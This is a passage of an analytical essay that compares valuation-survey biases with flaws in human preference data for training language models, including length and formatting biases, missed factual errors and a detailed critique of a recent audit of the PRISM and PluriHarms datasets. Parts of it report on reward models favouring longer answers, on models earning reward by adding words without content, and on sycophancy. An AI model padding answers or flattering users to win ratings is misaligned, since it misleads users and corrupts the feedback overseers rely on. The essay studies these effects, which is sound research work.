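In *How People Respond to Contingent Valuation Questions*, Schkade and Payne (1994) had people think aloud while they named the most they would pay to protect waterfowl from waste-oil ponds, the same problem as in the Atlanta shopping-mall survey. Some reasoned that if every household did its share, nobody would have to pay much. Others thought of what they usually gave to charity, or wanted to show concern for the environment in general. Some said they had made up a number.

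Thoughts like these would explain why the amounts hardly rose with the number of birds, but they don't show that all survey answers are made up. These people answered an open-ended question, a format the NOAA panel had advised against, and wanting to pay one's fair share is a legitimate reason to support a tax. Shoppers who thought aloud in front of a researcher might not match economic theory much better.

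Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, built a general theory from such findings. On their account, someone who hears about dying birds has a feeling about it, and the strength of that feeling determines their answer on whatever scale the survey provides. Dollars are one such scale, but an awkward one, because they have no upper limit and people disagree about what counts as a large amount. If so, average dollar answers should rank public issues in much the same order as ratings of importance, but with more variation between people. The evidence they assembled fits both predictions.

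The matching order is weak support for the theory, since people with ordinary economic preferences would also pay most for what they consider most important. The theory explains responses to price less well. In the Alaska survey, the share of yes votes fell by half between $10 and $120, but the cost should hardly matter if a vote only expressed a feeling about oil spills.

### Paying to feel good

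Kahneman and Knetsch had already offered a narrower explanation in *Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992), which reported their embedding experiment. They argued that people who say they would pay for a public good are buying the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, now usually called warm glow, and that a small cause can provide about as much of this satisfaction as a large one. They asked one group how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes and other groups how much they would pay. People generally said they would pay more for the causes that the first group found more satisfying.

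One reply is that people find it satisfying to contribute to things they value, so the two answers would be correlated even if the amounts measured value perfectly. Some economists, including V. Kerry Smith in *Arbitrary Values, Good Causes, and Premature Verdicts* (1992), also complained that the survey described the goods too vaguely.

Another reply is that warm glow is a real benefit. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, models donors who care about both the total provided and having given some of it themselves. The model explains real donations as well as stated ones, so warm glow is not peculiar to surveys. It still causes trouble for an agency that wants to know how much households value an unspoiled coast, because their answers also reflect the enjoyment of contributing to the escort ships. A compulsory tax should reduce the problem, since people have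 less reason to feel generous about paying what everyone has to pay.

### Ignored attributes, automatic yeses and protests

People in a choice experiment may simplify the task by ignoring some attributes, which economists call attribute non-attendance. This distorts the results most when the ignored attribute is the price. In the made-up coastal task, a protected mile was worth ten cents. If half the respondents ignored the cost, the estimated weight on a dollar would fall by roughly half, and a mile would appear to be worth about twenty cents, even though respondents valued the coast no more than before.

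Asking people what they ignored only partly solves this. Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi (2010), in *Dealing with Ignored Attributes in Choice Experiments on Valuation of Sweden's Environmental Quality Objectives*, found that people who said they had ignored an attribute tended to give it less weight, but not zero. Setting those weights to zero would therefore overcorrect.

Yea-saying is agreeing to pay in order to please the interviewer or support the cause, with little regard for the amount. In *Yea-Saying in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Blamey, Bennett and Morrison (1999) studied answer options that let people support a program without agreeing to pay for it. If the share who agree to pay drops when such an option is available, some of the original yeses expressed support for the cause rather than willingness to pay.

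A protest answer, by contrast, understates how much the respondent values the good. She refuses to pay because she objects to something about the question, like the respondents to the Alaskan survey who thought the oil companies should pay. Researchers usually identify protests with a follow-up question and often drop them, which can change the result considerably. Suppose 20 of 100 people answer zero in protest and the other 80 offer $50 on average. The average is $40 with the protesters and $50 without them.

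An annotator who must choose between two responses can't say yes to everything, but she can still protest without anyone noticing. Her label looks like any other even if she thinks the prompt shouldn't have been answered or that her values have nothing to do with it. PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings, asked people how the response they had chosen performed on several attributes and let them answer "not applicable." In ordinary conversations, people gave that answer 21 percent of the time when asked whether the response reflected their values, and a form without that option would have recorded numbers from them instead.

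### Length, from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have suspected for years that length is the main shortcut in preference data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined human judgments of answers to general questions. People had preferred the longer answer only 55.7 percent of the time, but the scores of a reward model trained on these judgments had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

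To see what the training had improved, they compared answers of similar length from before and after. Only 2 percent of the gain in reward came from anything besides length. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the model they had started from in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. AI judges made these comparisons, though, and they may favor length too. On a set of technical questions, where upvotes replaced annotators' labels, 53 percent of the gain in reward came from something other than length. The models were small and are now old.

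Public leaderboards supply far more human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, adjusted its rankings for style. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is the difference in some feature of their responses, such as length, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature. The estimated weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56 percent of the time. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

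More recent data are more mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference few people would notice. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous models. In their fullest analysis, of 127,092 votes, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3 percent, bold text by 11.0 percent and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8 percent. A response with one of these advantages would beat an otherwise equal rival 52 to 54 percent of the time. These effects can't be compared directly with the 2024 weights because the two studies scaled the differences between responses differently.

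Such estimates depend heavily on which other features the analyst includes. The estimate for bold text was 27.0 percent when bold was the only feature, 19.0 percent alongside other kinds of formatting, and 11.0 percent after Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. Longer answers tend to contain more of everything, and no regression can reliably separate the effects of features that nearly always appear together.

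PRISM ratings show a similar pattern on a different scale. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) relates 29,347 of them to features of the responses, comparing only responses to the same prompt. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, the figure for length was only 1.84. The 5.56 figure was already adjusted for which model wrote each response, so it can't be explained by wordy models being better liked in general.

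### One correlation, several explanations

Suppose annotators care only about correct facts, each of which adds 0.1 to a response's score, and every 100 extra words usually bring two more facts. A researcher who measures length but not facts will find that 100 extra words add 0.2 to the score, although the annotators don't care about length. A reward model trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and a language model trained with it can then earn a higher reward by adding words without adding facts.

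At least three explanations fit a correlation between length and preference, and they predict different results in other tests:

| Why longer responses win | Add words but no content | Have experts check the content | Give people more time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use length as a shortcut for judging quality | Still helps | Longer responses are no better | Preference for length shrinks |
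| People like detail | Does not help | More detail, but not necessarily more accurate | Preference remains |
| Longer responses tend to be more correct | Does not help | Longer responses are better | Preference remains or grows |

All three may be true of different people, or of the same person on different prompts.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the first kind of test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote responses to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and several reward models and AI judges also judged the pairs.

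People did like lists when the content was supposed to be the same, and the reward models chose the structured version about as often as people did. For vague or jargon-filled responses, the reward models disagreed with the majority human preference on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so on average people in this experiment mildly disliked the features that the reward models favored.

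The training data may be one source of the difference. In a sample of the data behind these reward models, when only one response in a pair had a list, the response with the list was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1 percent of the data were enough to cause a significant bias toward a format.

It is hard to vary an answer's length while holding its content fixed. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short version states that exercise strengthens the heart and reduces stress. The long version adds that it should be aerobic, last at least 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. The long version is clumsily written, but it also contains more information. Even if people reject padding, they may still want longer answers when the extra words contain something useful.

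For formatting, the test doesn't show whether someone chooses a list because it looks organized, which is a shortcut, or because she can find what she needs in it, which is a good reason. Timing how long people take to find a fact in each version would help distinguish the two.

### Confident mistakes

Expert checks show that raters give too little weight to factual errors, a more worrying shortcut than relying on length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of people score responses from 1 to 5 while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, which looks like attribute non-attendance, with raters overlooking these errors because checking a fact takes more work than noticing a refusal.

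The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The correlation between how assertive a response seemed and its overall quality score was 0.68.

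The researchers were checking their own hypothesis, and they admit that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They also excluded refusals, which made up 3.5 percent of ordinary responses and 24 percent of cautious ones. Even so, the result is hard to explain as a taste for confident prose, because the question was whether the response contained a factual error.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji deliberately introduced faults into the answers being judged. Their judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved AI evaluators' judgments but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers. A separate accuracy score apparently doesn't help people who can't tell, or don't check, whether a statement is true.

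There is less evidence on reading time. *Giving Respondents Time to Think in Contingent Valuation Studies* (Whittington, Smith and colleagues, 1992) found that households in Nigeria offered to pay less for better water supplies when they had a night to think about it. A similar experiment with model responses would make annotators spend a randomly chosen minimum time on each pair and check whether the appeal of length and formatting fades. Compar:IA offers a rough substitute. The advantage of bold text, which is visible at a glance, was 15.8 percent in single exchanges but 3.1 percent when the user had continued the conversation before voting. The advantage of varied vocabulary, which takes reading to notice, hardly changed. But users chose whether to continue, and a longer conversation doesn't prove that they read more closely.

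If style were only a bias, removing its influence from a leaderboard should bring the ranking closer to outside measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing a leaderboard with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after they adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 after they also adjusted for length and language. The drop for formatting is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the adjustment helped. It may have removed some real quality along with the bias, because better models may organize their answers better.

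### Agreement and flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. The edited pairs seem to contradict this, since people chose the flattering version only about half the time. AI judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

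The two results may not conflict. The edited flattery was blatant, with phrases praising the user's "insightful question". More importantly, the judges were reading flattery of an imaginary user, because a language model had written the prompts and the opinions in them, such as the claim that modern art is lazy. Users may react differently when a response agrees with their own opinions, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. A proper test would first collect people's opinions and then show them responses that agree or disagree.

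Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that tone also correlates with winning. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and very negative responses beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The tone that wins can depend on the request, so a single weight for cheerfulness would be misleading.

### The reasons people give

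Before rating any responses, the PRISM participants said how important various attributes were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether these priorities predicted the participants' ratings. On average, the priorities did not predict ratings when the researchers measured the attributes from the text, for instance by counting names and numbers as a sign of factual content. But people who prioritized an attribute did give higher ratings to responses from models that other participants considered strong on that attribute. A person may know that she values informative answers without knowing that length makes an answer seem informative to her.

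The reasons they gave for particular choices followed the same pattern. When people said they had chosen a response for its helpfulness, they had usually rated it as helpful, but the reasons were only weakly related to any measured feature. Follow-up questions can therefore show how a response seemed to people, but regression is needed to find out what made it seem that way. Specific requests were more informative, since people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments did give length less weight in their other conversations.

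### Opinions about the topic

When someone rates a response about abortion or immigration, the rating may express her attitude to the subject. A pairwise comparison removes the simplest form of this problem, because annoyance at the topic lowers her opinion of both responses equally. The problem returns when the responses lean in different directions, because her choice can then express which side she is on instead of which response is better.

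According to Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's theory, one sign that people are expressing an attitude is that their ratings on different scales all reflect the same general liking. Ratings of model responses show some of this pattern. In PRISM, models that people rated highly on one attribute tended to be rated highly on all seven, with an average correlation of 0.92 between attributes across the 21 models. Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence by showing annotators responses that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a true statement false.

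Even after Chen and colleagues removed general liking from the PRISM data, people's priorities still predicted which models they rated highly, attribute by attribute. The relationship vanished when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute.

The evidence on political topics is only suggestive. In PRISM, length counted for 1.68 points more per standard deviation in conversations about controversial subjects. In Zilinskas and colleagues' separate analyses of each Compar:IA topic, the advantage of bold text was 63.7 percent for politics and government, compared with 22.3 percent overall, though the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. People may rely on appearance when a question has no checkable answer. But both studies compared responses to the same prompt without recording which side each response took, so neither can show whether people favored responses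 that matched their own opinions.

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The researchers varied which method was paired with which conclusion, so the quality of the method could not explain the results. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing and better conducted.

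A developer could copy this design by writing two responses to a political question that argue equally well for opposite sides, then exchanging their conclusions for half of the annotators. The annotators would state their own views some weeks earlier, so that being asked doesn't prompt them to make their judgments match. If annotators in both halves judge the response whose conclusion they agree with to be better argued, the labels record political opinions, and a reward model trained on them will learn the opinions of the people the vendor happened to hire.

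## Audits of existing preference datasets

A developer who buys or downloads a preference dataset usually can't bring its annotators back for another experiment, but can still audit the recorded answers for signs that they aren't preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied ideas from survey research to two public datasets and concluded that much of current RLHF "models noise as signal." This appears to be the fullest such audit so far. Their classification of answers is useful, but most of their headline numbers shrink or become ambiguous when checked against the paper's appendices.

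### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds and propose signs by which to recognize each:

- Non-attitudes show up as ratings of the same item that vary widely from one occasion to the next, although nothing in the item gives the annotator a reason to be in two minds.
- Constructed preferences change when someone puts the same request in different words.
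- Measurement artifacts come from a fault in the task or in the way the annotator did it, such as misunderstanding the scale. They include answers that depend on the order of presentation and high scores for obvious failures.
- Genuine preferences reflect what the annotator values. They stay much the same over time and across wordings, fit her answers to related questions, and predict what she does. They can still waver if she hasn't made up her mind.

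These signs overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one can give identical answers, so the classification depends partly on judging whether anyone could have a preference.

### Two datasets not built for an audit

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant typed an opening message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at every turn for the participant to rate. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own views.

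*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. People rated prompts, not responses, so this isn't preference data in the usual sense, but developers need such judgments to decide what a model should refuse.

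PRISM and PluriHarms both record who gave each rating, so Ghafouri and colleagues could use software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent). One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to run a nuclear reactor dangerously and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

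### What the headline numbers count

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses. In nearly all the others, the participant had rated two similar but different responses to the same prompt, and the slider is meant to let participants score different responses differently.

The PRISM totals are also hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 similar pairs in their main analysis but 43,933 in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, and 54.9 percent of the larger set were inconsistent. The average difference of 23.7 points reported in the main analysis fits the larger set better. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to differ by at least 58 points on average to produce that figure. In the larger set, about 54 or 55 percent of pairs are inconsistent whether the threshold is loose or requires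 a perfect match. That rate should fall as the threshold tightens, because people ought to give closer scores to more similar responses, so the software was probably not measuring how similar the rated responses were.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. They treat these as ratings on different occasions, but many probably came from a single screen. PRISM participants saw two responses from one model at every turn after the first, and a model may well give the same stock reply twice to a polite thank-you. In one pair, the participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," and the model's reply mentioned investing. Few people would have exactly that exchange in two conversations. The public data include a conversation number and a turn number for every rating, so anyone could check whether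 paired ratings came from the same turn.

If the two replies were on one screen, the scores of 100 and 50 don't show an opinion changing over time. The participant may not have read closely, or may have thought she had to pick a winner. The slider could also explain some of the variation. A competent reply to "Hello" is arguably either perfect or average, so a participant who always found it acceptable might still score it differently each time. A pairwise comparison would avoid this problem.

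Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, and they acknowledge that the shares do not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole, which contains 68,371 ratings.

The researchers also classified the items themselves, and considered a preference implausible if they couldn't imagine what it would be. Because they used the content to choose the category, it was almost automatic that all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, would be classified as non-attitudes. They nonetheless present this as evidence that the categories capture something real. A better test would be to have outside readers predict, from the text alone, which items people rate inconsistently.

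The PluriHarms figure has a different problem. Its 673 observations come from about 100 people and just seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" answers came from people who rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, which is the response the researchers were hoping for. (The main text and the appendix define the categories differently here, and only the appendix's definition fits the totals.)

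The three remaining pairs give the best evidence in the paper. One researcher judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent, but a person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22 percent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, although the two prompts' average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. In the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Those two prompts may not be quite equivalent, since one is about overriding a control system and the other is about maximizing power output, which sounds less like sabotage. Still, the difference is large given that both requests involve defeating a reactor's safety systems.

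### Consistent annotators and strict ones

The claim with the largest practical consequence is that inconsistent annotators are also lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings drawn at random}}$$

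A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of her ratings. Most annotators averaged less than 1, so their judgments had some structure. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and her average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive.

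But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to extreme, so an annotator who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a severe one should have a high variance within the theme, and the ratio penalizes her for it.

The limits of the scale may add to the problem. On a scale that stops at 100, someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful looks consistent because her ratings have little room to vary. Dividing by the annotator's own overall variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose two annotators each apply a fixed standard, giving 100 to every prompt that exceeds it and 0 to the rest. The strict one gives 100 to 80 percent of all prompts and the lenient one to 20 percent, so both have an overall variance of 1,600. On ten serious prompts about child safety, the strict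 annotator gives every prompt 100, so her ratio is zero. The lenient annotator gives 100 to the worst five and 0 to the others, so her ratio is about 1.7, even though both applied their standards perfectly. In a theme of mild prompts the pattern would reverse, so how much of the correlation this explains depends on the mix of themes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the reported figure may combine the results of two opposite filters. They also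 state in the abstract that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half moves the overall average by half that gap, or 6.6 points.

Some labels would flip whichever annotators Ghafouri and colleagues removed. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, with 64 percent at the three middle levels of harm, where a small change in ratings can push the majority across 50. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with removing half of the annotators at random. They also didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

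### Objections to the audit

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is that developers could handle inconsistency with a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate error rate for each annotator. They correctly reply that an error rate can't distinguish an annotator who has no preference from one whose preference depends on the wording. They also argue that the errors are biased toward leniency and so don't fit a standard noise model, but this argument depends on the doubtful ratio.

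The effect of wording averaged out for the two software prompts but not for the two reactor prompts. This only partly supports the related objection that errors average out over thousands of labels.

Most inconsistent annotators may also not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. But someone can pass a check and still skim many other items, and the PRISM cases that probably came from one screen look more like skimming than a lack of opinions.

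The paper partly accepts two objections. The first is that human preferences may matter less as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check, though safety training and evaluation still use them. The second is that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data companies train on. The evidence better supports the more cautious abstract in the ICML listing, where the paper is titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. That abstract gives none of the figures and only raises the question of whether RLHF treats noise as signal.

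### When people read the question differently

An annotator can pass every consistency test and still answer a different question from the one the developer intended. When asked which response is more helpful, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for a next step. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups. Without invariance, an average over the groups mixes answers to different questions.

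The usual test is called differential item functioning. Researchers match people from two groups who answer most questions alike, then look for questions on which the groups still differ. Those questions may mean something different to each group, or they may reflect a real difference in values, so researchers usually interview people as well.

Qiu and colleagues had annotators repeat some of their similarity ratings on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the annotator's first, whereas random ratings would be that close about half the time. But chance-corrected agreement between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. Annotators seem to have had fairly steady but differing ideas of what it takes for two responses to mean the same thing.

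Kirk and colleagues found that one small model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. These participants might want different things from a model, understand "good" differently, or just ask about different topics. Which explanation is right matters to developers who want to adapt models to different groups.

A developer can separate the first two explanations by asking both "Which is more helpful?" and "Which would you rather receive?" about the same responses. If two groups disagree on the first question but agree on the second, they probably differ over the word "helpful," and the developer should define it. If they disagree on both, they probably want different things.

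### An audit for new data

The tests that valuation researchers use can be turned into a set of extra items for a new preference dataset. Each kind of validity needs its own items, because an annotator who does well on one test may fail another:

| | Items to add | Statistic to report | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | A "can't judge" option, and interviews with 10 to 20 annotators about what they think the question means | Share of "can't judge" answers for each topic, and share of interviewees who describe the intended question | The instructions are unclear, or these annotators lack the knowledge to judge |
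| Construct validity | Responses with planted errors, and two equivalent wordings of the question assigned at random | Win rate by number of errors, and difference in choices between wordings | Labels miss large differences in quality, or depend on the wording |
| Criterion validity | Hidden comparisons with answers that experts have checked | Accuracy, separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and shorter | Annotators can't recognize the better response, or judge by appearance |
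| Reliability | Repeated comparisons in a later session, half with the responses in reverse order | Agreement for each grade and each order, with a margin of error | Single labels are weak evidence of a preference |

Splitting test results by response length or order can reveal biases that the overall score doesn't show. Suppose annotators choose the correct response in 75 percent of the hidden comparisons. If they are right 90 percent of the time when the correct response is longer but 60 percent when it is shorter, much of their apparent skill comes from choosing long responses. If they repeat 80 percent of their choices when they see the responses again in the same order but only 65 percent when the order is reversed, position is affecting their answers.

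As in the proposed experiment with different screens, a second group should see the original wording to provide a baseline.

Annotators shouldn't be able to spot the repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving at least 20 items between an original and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. They also suggest drawing repeats at random within each type of content, so that the easiest comparisons don't dominate. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what people want robots to do, repeats the same 20 scenarios for every participant. This makes participants comparable, since nobody gets an easier set, but it doesn't show how stable their answers to the other scenarios are. A dataset builder could combine the two approaches by repeating a few comparisons for everyone and drawing the other repeats at random.

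Qiu and colleagues also include pairs of identical responses. In a preference dataset, an annotator who calls one of two identical responses "much better" is either not reading or not using the scale as intended. These items cost little and can be checked without an expert.

Builders should report raw agreement together with a figure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

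*PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI systems use what they remember about people, shows why both raw agreement and kappa are necessary. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5 percent of the time. But two people who accept that many pairs would also agree 99.5 percent of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero. The annotators weren't careless, but almost every pair passed, so they had hardly any opportunity to show that they could recognize a bad one. In a retest of pairwise comparisons where neither side is favored, chance agreement is 50 percent, so 68 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.36.

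### How many repeats are enough?

The 68 percent retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from only 75 comparisons. To estimate such a rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.68 \times 0.32}{0.03^2} \approx 930$$

independent repeats. About 335 would be enough for a margin of 5 points.

Repeats from the same annotator aren't independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the number needed for the 3-point margin grows with the number of repeats each annotator does:

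| Repeats per annotator | Total repeats | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 930 | 930 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 260 |
| 20 | 2,700 | 135 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 101 |

It is therefore much cheaper to get a few repeats from many people than many repeats from a few. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5 percent of the items adds 500 judgments and $250, and estimates the agreement of those five people to within about 4 points. But five people are too few to estimate how consistent such annotators are in general, and the margin for that is about 13 points.

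Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated comparisons per annotator when judging individuals. With 20, an annotator whose true agreement rate is 68 percent could easily score between 48 and 88 percent. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers easy comparisons at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators or weight each one precisely.

Comparing grades requires less data. Suppose the true repeat rates match those in the memory study, 74 percent for "much better" choices and 59 percent for "slightly better" ones. A developer would then need about 150 independent repeats of each grade, far more than that study had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

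Long technical comparisons cost far more than 50 cents. If each one cost $20, the 1,300 repeats from 260 annotators would cost $26,000, or about 5 percent of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes. Buyers already expect to throw away much of the first batches, so they could run the audit during those first weeks and fix the instructions before spending most of the money.

### What existing documentation allows

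Few public datasets would support the whole audit. Ghafouri and colleagues say they used PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the necessary repeats and variations in wording, and rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. Lambert says that even NVIDIA's HelpSteer data are not fully open, and that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the data.

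Interface design also limits what an auditor can find. Lambert notes that Arena lets voters declare a tie, while Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-step scale with no midpoint, so an auditor can't tell from those ratings how often annotators had no preference.

Several recent datasets allow parts of the audit:

| Dataset | What an auditor could test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Whether ratings fit people's stated priorities, and whether groups differ | People rated different conversations, and the repeats are accidental |
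| PluriHarms | Whether ratings rise with the intended level of harm, and whether groups read the same prompts differently | Nobody rated the same prompt twice |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Whether people repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones | Only 75 repeats, from 10 people |
| Qiu and colleagues | Self-consistency with the order reversed, and attention to identical responses | The ratings concern similarity, not preference |
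| *LLMAdBench* | Whether group preferences are stable, and whether annotators pass a question with a checkable answer | A stable average doesn't show that individuals are reliable |
| *RobotEQ 3.0* | How steady each participant is on the same 20 scenarios | Steadiness on other scenarios is unknown |

PluriHarms comes closest to supporting a scope test. Li and colleagues intended each prompt to have a particular level of harm, and these levels had a correlation of 0.59 with people's average ratings. A language model wrote the prompts, so part of the mismatch may come from prompts that missed their intended level. All 100 annotators rated the same prompts and described their backgrounds and values, so the data are also well suited to testing whether groups interpret harm differently. For example, annotators with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated and more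 liberal annotators gave lower ones. However, personal traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

PRISM has the most thorough documentation of the six. Kirk and colleagues give each participant a code that links every rating to a detailed profile, and report the pay, dates and recruitment method. They also disclose that attacks on their server interrupted some people's sessions on two days, which could help an auditor explain odd ratings from those days. Ai and colleagues randomized the order of responses in *LLMAdBench* and based their main results on labels that passed quality checks.

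Filtering out unreliable judgments is sensible, but it can hide the problem an auditor is looking for. The memory dataset excludes 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. A reader who has only the remaining 821 can't tell how often annotators failed the checks or whether the exclusions changed the results.

Criterion validity is the one property an outsider can check in almost any preference dataset. Experts can judge a random sample of the published pairs and compare their verdicts with the labels, without any help from the original annotators. About 290 pairs would estimate a match rate near 75 percent to within 5 points. The other tests depend on information that nobody can reconstruct later. A dataset builder should therefore publish the following with each judgment:

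- a code for the annotator, and the time and session of the judgment;
- the exact wording of the instructions and the position of each response on the screen;
- the original grade, including ties and "can't judge" answers, before anyone reduces it to a winner;
- a mark for repeats, planted errors and hidden comparisons;
- the reason for exclusion, if the builder left the judgment out of the final data.

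## Where the comparison with valuation surveys breaks down

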